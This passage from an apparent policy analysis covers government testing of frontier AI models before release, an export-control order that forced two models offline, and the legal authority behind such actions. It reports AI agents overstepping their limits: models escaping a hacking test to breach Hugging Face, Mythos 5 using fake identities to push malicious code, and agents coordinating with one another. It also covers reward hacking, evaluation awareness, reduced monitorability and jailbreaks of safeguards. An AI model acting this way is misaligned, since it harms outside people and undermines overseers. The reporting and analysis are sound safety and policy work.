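The strongest answer to this objection is that the NSA has some of the government's best cyber specialists. If the ONCD plan meant the NSA, the Pentagon could probably run good hacking tests, but it would still need other people to judge whether a model treats benefit claims fairly. Horizon reported that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the testing instead.

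### How much delay would a review cause?

If agencies can't use a new model until it passes a review that starts on the day of its public release, they have to keep using the previous model during the review. If every model passes, the share of time they spend one model behind the public is the length of the review divided by the time between releases. With a 30-day review and a new model every 90 days, agencies would be one model behind a third of the time.

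| Length of review | New model every 90 days | New model every 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 17% of the time, or 61 days a year | 13%, or 46 days |
| 30 days | 33%, or 122 days | 25%, or 91 days |
| 90 days | 100%, or 365 days | 75%, or 274 days |

A 15-day review looks tolerable in both cases. If a review took 90 days and a new model came out every 90 days, agencies would get each model on the day its successor came out, so they would never have the newest one.

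How much a review's delay matters depends on the work. An office that uses AI to draft letters would barely notice being a model behind, but a security team could be searching its network for flaws with the old model while attackers searched with the new one. The new model might also be safer than the old one, in which case the review would prolong the use of the less safe model.

Testing before release would reduce the delay. If the reviewers could use the 30-day early-access window, a 15- or 30-day review might not delay agencies. A 90-day review would still run for 60 days after release, so agencies would be behind the latest release two-thirds of the time if a new model came out every 90 days, or half the time if one came out every 120 days. Early testing would need the developer's consent and would work only for models the window covers.

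Repeating a full review after every model update would delay agencies' access to the latest version. If a developer updated its model every 45 days and each update needed a 30-day review, agencies would have the current version for only 15 days out of every 45. A shorter retest, limited to what had changed, would be more practical.

Congress may soon make long reviews harder to fit in. A House subcommittee's draft for the next defence bill, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would set a goal of getting AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The draft also calls for adversarial testing and checks on suppliers. A 30-day review starting at release would take up the whole period, so the Pentagon would have to do its other security work at the same time to meet the goal. A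 90-day review would take three times as long as the goal allows.

### Would a review have caught the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available case for judging what a deployment review could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the models that escaped from its hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

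A federal review before deployment could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale that federal customers could use from 10 July, was also involved. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so it would have had no reason to submit it for review.

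Reviewers could still have tested Sol without its usual safeguards, which might have shown how far it could get in a long attack. They could also have looked at what it did when it couldn't finish a task by permitted means. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI later found that its agents had increasingly learned during one training run to exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. A tester can check for this fairly simply by giving a model a broken tool and seeing whether it reports the problem or gets around a restriction. An agency would want to know this before connecting the model to its own systems. It isn't clear whether Sol would have failed such a test.

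Reviewers should test the safeguards separately. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the version that agencies received was much less dangerous than the one in the experiment. But this is the company's assessment of its own product, and an outside reviewer could have checked it.

Reviewers might also have asked OpenAI about recent incidents. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, 12 days before GPT-5.6's public release, and a team had noticed related behaviour about a month earlier. But the staff who handled the alert decided the test didn't need to stop. A company that misjudges a warning may not think to report it, so reviewers would have had to ask for the records.

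The start date would also have mattered. A 15-day review starting at the public release on 9 July would have ended on 24 July, three days after OpenAI linked its models to the attack. A 15-day review starting at the limited release in late June would probably have ended before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the link. Only the 90-day review, ending on 7 October, would have given reviewers time to read the technical report of 26 August.

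A power to suspend a model after an incident would have depended less on this kind of luck. Officials with that power could have paused agencies' use of Sol on 21 July, or limited it to the chat window, until OpenAI explained what had happened. Switching to another company's model would not clearly have solved the problem, because Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

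Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded by seeking rules on how developers contain their models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Such rules could cover a company's internal tests, which a deployment review would not.

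## What have government tests of unreleased models found?

Nearly everything the public knows about government tests of unreleased models comes from two bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The NSA's benchmark under the June order is classified. Findings from the two bodies have led developers to repair their safeguards, in one case within a working day. Evidence that a test delayed a release is much harder to find.

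### What testers receive

A tester normally uses an unreleased model much as a customer would, by sending it requests through an API. But developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A tester who gets only refusals learns little about how well a model can hack, and an attacker might later get past those refusals or steal the weights.

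Testers also need the ordinary version, to find out how hard it is to get around its safeguards. Suppose an unrestricted model can plan a serious attack, but a skilled team fails to get the same help from the ordinary version after two weeks of trying. The developer could reasonably release the ordinary version and guard the weights closely. If the team got past the safeguards in an afternoon, releasing it would be far more dangerous.

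Documentation saves testers time. In 2025 Anthropic gave both institutes details of how its safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak, along with several versions of the system, from unprotected to fully protected. Few real attackers would have that information, but attackers could keep trying for months after a release, while a government team may have only a few weeks before it.

### What a test consists of

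AISI uses two main kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each challenge tests a specific skill, and success is easy to check because testers only need to see whether the model retrieved the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link dozens of steps across several machines, as a real intruder would. In both, testers limit how long the model can work by capping the number of tokens (fragments of text) it can read and write.

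Biological tests are less direct, because testers can't responsibly make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help to see whether it works. Instead, they might ask the model to plan laboratory work or explain why an experiment failed, and compare its answers with those of human experts. Some studies give one group of novices the model and another only the internet, then compare how well the groups do on harmless laboratory tasks. A high score on written questions shows that a model has the knowledge, but a novice may still lack the practical skill to use it.

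Both institutes have published more detail about hacking than about biology, probably in part because publishing detailed biological results could be dangerous. Their publications are therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly they test for biological risks.

### CAISI's agreements and its 40 evaluations

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI's agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

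By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of leading models that were still unreleased. The total may also include tests of models already on sale, and NIST didn't say how many models the evaluations covered or how many evaluations led to a change. NIST's announcement said the agreements help drive "voluntary product improvements" but gave no examples.

CAISI has been more open about the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which anyone could already download. With an unreleased American model, it has to protect the developer's trade secrets, and a detailed report might also show attackers what to try. These are fair reasons to withhold some results, but CAISI could publish a list of the models it tested and note whether each developer changed anything. That would reveal little and would let outsiders judge whether the programme works.

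The institutes published more detail in late 2024, in reports on their joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. The American testers also found that publicly known techniques got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Both reports came out after the models were released, and neither described a delay to the release. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the challenges are far too easy for 2026 models.

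### Findings that led to fixes

The best public example of CAISI's influence is its work on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and take actions for its user. CAISI got early access in July 2025 to learn how the system worked, and then tried to break into the released product. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had fixed both flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

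The fix protected users quickly, but the system had already launched with the flaws. Early access gave the testers a useful head start on understanding the system, though not enough time to find the flaws before launch.

In 2025, AISI tried to get around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It submitted more than a dozen reports, which led to engineering fixes and further training of the filters that look for dangerous requests. Both institutes also tested the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. One weakness they found was so general that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching a single case.

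All these fixes changed the protections around a model and left its abilities as they were. This is unsurprising because a developer can adjust a filter in days, while removing a model's skill at hacking or biology would take more training and could make it worse at legitimate work. Training the model to refuse is easier. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. It also fixed problems found by outside testers, but the figures don't show how much those testers contributed or whether any of them worked for a government.

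### AISI's test of Mythos Preview

AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and published unusually detailed results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

The more realistic test was a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 out of 10 attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

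Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure doesn't show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

The two ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The result is a reason for concern for a town with old software and no security staff, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a bank that monitors its network around the clock.

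In another respect, the test probably understated the model's abilities. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

The results don't seem to have changed the model or its release. Anthropic had said it restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model had already done to real software, and AISI did not report any change to the model or its safeguards. The test was still useful to other governments and potential customers, who needed an independent check of Anthropic's claim because a company can benefit commercially from describing its product as too powerful to sell.

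### The test that reached real people

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in an AISI test "engaged in sustained, unsanctioned activity" against real people and organisations while they were supposed to be solving hacking challenges, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The agents were running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both already had outside users. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the filters that normally block malicious activity. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that AISI discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

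In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to persuade its maintainer. Another agent left public messages inviting other agents to work with it, and some found and used the material it had left behind. AISI believes nobody was harmed.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and traced 17 of the actions to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes these 17 actions to 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). Only one of the other 79 runs (about 1%) included unsanctioned actions. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference between the models, although the runs may not have been exactly comparable.

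The test's design contributed to the problem. The instructions did not rule out using the open internet or deceiving people, the challenges were almost impossible, and nobody monitored the agents as they worked. These are serious mistakes for a testing institute. But a person hired to do the same job would not need to be told to leave strangers alone, so the models' behaviour is still informative.

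AISI spent the next three months investigating why it happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prone to this behaviour.

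This test seems to have had the widest effects of any published government test. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and designs its tests assuming that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. By October, AISI had also improved its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems (AISI, 2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treated the incident, and three others the company had reported in July, as failures of operational security. It also identified two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Both companies had also had incidents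 in their own tests, so AISI's findings can only be part of the reason.

### Models that recognise a test

Some tests measure a model's conduct instead of its skill, for example whether it stays within its instructions when nobody seems to be watching. The results can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better than usual. This affects tests of skill less, because a model can't fake a completed attack, though it could deliberately underperform.

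Developers and outside reviewers both acknowledge the problem of evaluation awareness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised it in March when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes. OpenAI said in its September system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limited what its alignment tests could show. It also said that the model's "monitorability" had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how easily an overseer can detect bad behaviour, for instance by reading the model's reasoning.

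The July incident showed that suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people, it seems partly because it had concluded that they weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated. This is good advice because a model that makes up reasons to think its targets are imaginary could do the same inside an agency's network.

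Newer models behaved better in the follow-up experiments, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the test. Repeating the experiment can't settle the matter, since both explanations predict good behaviour. Testers would need records of how the models behave in ordinary use, or a test with nothing to suggest that it is one, and using the real internet was not enough to achieve this with Mythos 5.

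### Short tests and newer versions

A short testing window limits how many times testers can run a model, so they can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, about the rate for the models other than Mythos 5 in AISI's July test. A team that runs it 10 times has only a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 122 runs, the chance rises to 71%. An agency with thousands of staff would quickly reach that many runs and might well see the behaviour before the testers did.

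Long tasks make the problem worse because each run takes more time and computing power. Ten attempts by one version of one model at a single range, The Last Ones, can use up to a billion tokens.

The results also go out of date when the developer updates the model. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the launch. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since a gain at least that large would happen about 18% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before. Any assurance given to a power company based on the April result would have needed correcting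 in May.

Progress across the industry also makes old tests less useful. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long people would take. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

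If models keep improving at this rate, testers will have to keep building new tests. AISI has said that ranges without defences will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the best models, and it plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response. If a government wrote a fixed hacking test into its purchasing rules, every leading model could score close to full marks within a year.

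### What METR could establish about Anthropic

It is harder to judge a developer's whole case for a model's safety than to measure one ability. METR tried to do this in the autumn of 2026 with Anthropic's August risk report. One section of the report deals with misalignment, which means a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. Its argument has four main steps:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
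- The faults Anthropic knows about are unlikely to do much harm.
- A severe unknown fault that affects everything a model does is very unlikely.
- Anthropic's monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage from most remaining faults.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe as of July was probably low, but gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

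Their reason for agreeing matters for decisions about the next model. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, every improvement in its abilities weakens the case for trusting it. Good safeguards might still work on a more capable model, but METR was not willing to rely on them.

This was a fairly light review. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers could find weak steps in the argument and, by comparing the internal and public versions, see that Anthropic's monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not check the underlying test results, so they might have missed an error in the data.

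METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. However, it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, a disagreement that a reviewer would have missed by checking only whether the overall conclusion was reasonable.

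The extra access made it harder for METR to show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted material. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, and METR was uncertain how to interpret some of what it saw. CAISI would have the same problem with any detailed report on an unreleased model, and a classified test would leave readers with even less evidence.

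Even with full access, an auditor could not yet say with much confidence that a model with good scores on alignment tests is safe, only that the company ran the tests and reported the scores honestly. Cotra argued in September that proposals for outside "verifying" and "auditing" were ahead of the science, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She also pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has just taught its models to game the tests.

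## Is early access voluntary in practice, and what law supports it?

The June order disclaims any power to license models, so on paper a developer can hand over a model, hear what government testers found and launch it anyway. But within four weeks of the signing, the government had used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models and had persuaded OpenAI to postpone a public launch just by asking.

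### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days before the government acted. Fable was the toned-down version for ordinary customers, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. That evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

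Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had prompted the action. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, which came from David Sacks. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort against something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too.

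The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic's tests found that GPT-5.5 and an older Claude model could do the same, and over 80 security industry executives argued in an open letter that the threat was exaggerated, Spencer Fane reports. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and officials may have had classified reasons for concern.

Anthropic had also worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but this early access did not prevent a dispute afterwards. One source in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) said that an agreed system for rating the severity of jailbreaks might have avoided the export controls. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun work on such a system.

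### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

The rule therefore depends on nationality, which an AI company doesn't normally know. Blocking connections from abroad would have cut off an American travelling in Paris and still admitted a Brazilian student in Boston. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have had to check every user's identity documents, and businesses that had built the model into their products would have had to check their users as well. No company could arrange this in 90 minutes for hundreds of millions of users, and violations of export law can carry criminal penalties, so the only safe way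 to comply was to switch the models off.

Because Anthropic had to comply immediately, the order was in practice a general ban. With several months' notice, Anthropic might have built an identity check and kept serving Americans.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted the models gone for everyone. It quotes an official telling Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected. This is fairly good evidence, since an official worried only about foreigners would have had little reason to ask for a general pause.

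On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" using Mythos 5 from the ban, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions got access, DW reported. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This difference also suggests that officials cared more about knowing who was using a model than about users' nationality.

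### The terms of Anthropic's return

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. His letter listed the company's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic announced that it would give the government access to frontier models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Spencer Fane.

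The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Early access may therefore be less voluntary for Anthropic than for other developers. Section 3 of the June order has no penalty for declining, but if Anthropic stopped providing early access, officials could argue that it had broken the June settlement. It is unclear whether they would be right, because the full terms are secret. Lutnick's letter also sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offers no hearing or appeal.

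### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June, the day some organisations got Mythos 5 back. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it just gave officials a list. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, and *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) also described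 them as approved by the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have understood it that way too. According to DW, he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

OpenAI said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default", but it accepted the preview as the best route to a wide launch within weeks.

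On 8 July, Mitchell reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI also said it had a green light from the government's leadership, according to Fortune (2026). The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Altman described "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and told CNBC that the process had been very productive.

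These statements are hard to reconcile fully. Perhaps officials told OpenAI they had no remaining objections but did not regard that as approval. The company would still have had good reason to wait for the message.

### Who chooses the early customers?

Later in July, CNBC reported that officials were also taking over the developers' decisions about who could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Both partner lists would now need government approval, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. One source said Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of these approvals.

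CNBC quoted a White House official as saying that companies take part voluntarily and that officials do not "provide approvals for AI releases". That denial concerns releases, but CNBC's report was mainly about who receives early access. ONCD's index of withheld messages supports the report on that point, because it describes partners as "cleared" for early access. The first message dates from the day before both companies announced their limited access. The index doesn't show that Gold Eagle chose the partners, or that a developer would have faced a penalty for adding a customer without clearance.

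There is less evidence about the autumn. The last of these messages shows that officials were still clearing early customers in mid-September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered among the things outsiders did not know. The framework and the messages remain secret, so it is difficult to tell whether a particular autumn launch went through the process. The absence of a public fight like June's would not settle this, because a company could have dealt with officials' objections in private.

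### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without Congress. He writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials now determine the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do.

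Conner thinks the action against Anthropic works as a threat to every developer with a new model, and the order of events is the best evidence for his view. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and when the company refused, they used a legal order. Two weeks later OpenAI received a request and accepted it, though it had planned an open launch. OpenAI never said it agreed out of fear, but it almost certainly knew what had just happened to its main competitor.

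The administration's defenders can reasonably point out that the order creating the early-access scheme explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and that the export control rested on a separate law. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the White House briefing in August agreed to the framework. The government also has a real security interest in models that can find and exploit flaws in critical software, and both restrictions ended within three weeks. Even Conner allows that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

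The companies agreed after seeing the June order enforced, which weakens their agreement as evidence that early access is voluntary. But they may also have had commercial reasons to cooperate. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a voluntary scheme lets leading firms help write the rules and present themselves as the government's trusted partners, while smaller competitors struggle to join. On that view, the scheme could be bad for everyone else even if the companies sincerely agreed to it.

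"Licensing" also combines two requirements, giving the government early access and getting its consent to launch, and the evidence is stronger for the second. Nobody has shown that the government punished a developer for declining to provide early access. Anthropic had provided it, and got into trouble when it refused to take a model down. The events of June changed the risk of keeping a leading model on the market after officials had explicitly objected. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI in practice needed the government's consent to launch a model as capable as Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The same is unproven for other developers and for less capable models.

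Days before the June letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company objected to the process because the letter gave no details, there was no published standard, and it had no chance to respond. Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the government used emergency export controls and private pressure because it had no standard way to evaluate a model and no proportionate remedy.

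### What statute supports the action?

The early-access scheme doesn't need a statute as long as it remains voluntary, because officials can ask a company for almost anything. But they need statutory authority to order a company to withdraw a model. Lutnick cited two provisions, though a court might read both more narrowly than he did.

The first legal authority is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that lets the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department does this through "is informed" letters, which take effect immediately, without public notice and comment. It had previously used them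 to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick's order was broader than the regulation, which addresses military intelligence in particular countries. The order covered every foreign person anywhere, including a Canadian lawyer drafting contracts. Mayer Brown thinks these models' hacking skills gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

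The models may also not count as controlled "technology". The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item. The Biden administration had written a rule controlling model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

The hardest question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. A user of Fable sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule excluded merely potential access to technology from what counts as an export.

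The department could answer that ordinary use of a model is a controlled release because it allows distillation, in which a competitor copies much of the model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of this. But the same regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is difficult to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

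Rozenshtein also suggests a theory that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. In discussing export law and AI, Just Security gives the example of a foreign user who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. This theory avoids the problem of remote access, since the user clearly receives the answer. But it would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use, and Lutnick's letter named the models, not their outputs. To defend the total ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute in June.

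The weights fit export law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

Sanctions law offers an alternative, since the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the law bars the president from regulating "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

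Legal opinion on the order became more sceptical during June. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. *Harvard Law Review*'s essay found the legal basis novel and uncertain. The essay deserves more weight because it analysed the text, though neither author could consult a court ruling on the question.

Mayer Brown points out that the department could publish a control in a temporary category of the export list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. This would address the complaint about singling out one company, but not the doubt about the department's power over remote access. The House evidently took that doubt seriously, because in January 2026 it passed a bill to grant that power. The Senate had not acted on the bill by June.

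### Could the president require approval without Congress?

The legal case for a general approval requirement is even weaker. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. A rule that no frontier model may launch without federal approval would almost certainly need such authorisation. Just Security's essay argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory process that had no plausible basis in statute, and notes that the June order invokes no such basis.

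The government would probably rely on export law again. It could argue that Congress deliberately gave the executive broad discretion over sensitive technology, and that judges should defer on national security. The justices disagree about how strictly the major questions doctrine applies to national security. An 18-day restriction on one company might also look too small to be a "major question".

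A permanent requirement would be harder to defend, because the government would be using a law about exports to control sales to Americans. In earlier cases where Congress had considered giving an agency the disputed power but had not done so, the Court also counted that against the agency. The unfinished bill on remote access would therefore help a challenger.

Publishing an open-weight model online makes its weights available abroad, so it resembles an export more closely than answering prompts does. But a federal ban would also stop Americans from publishing and reading the weights. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the government little room to regulate these models.

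### Does the First Amendment protect a model?

Unlike export controls on a missile part, controls on a language model can raise free-speech questions because the model produces text. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI after the June order. In a post quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball urged lawyers to go beyond the familiar claim that code is speech and show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression.

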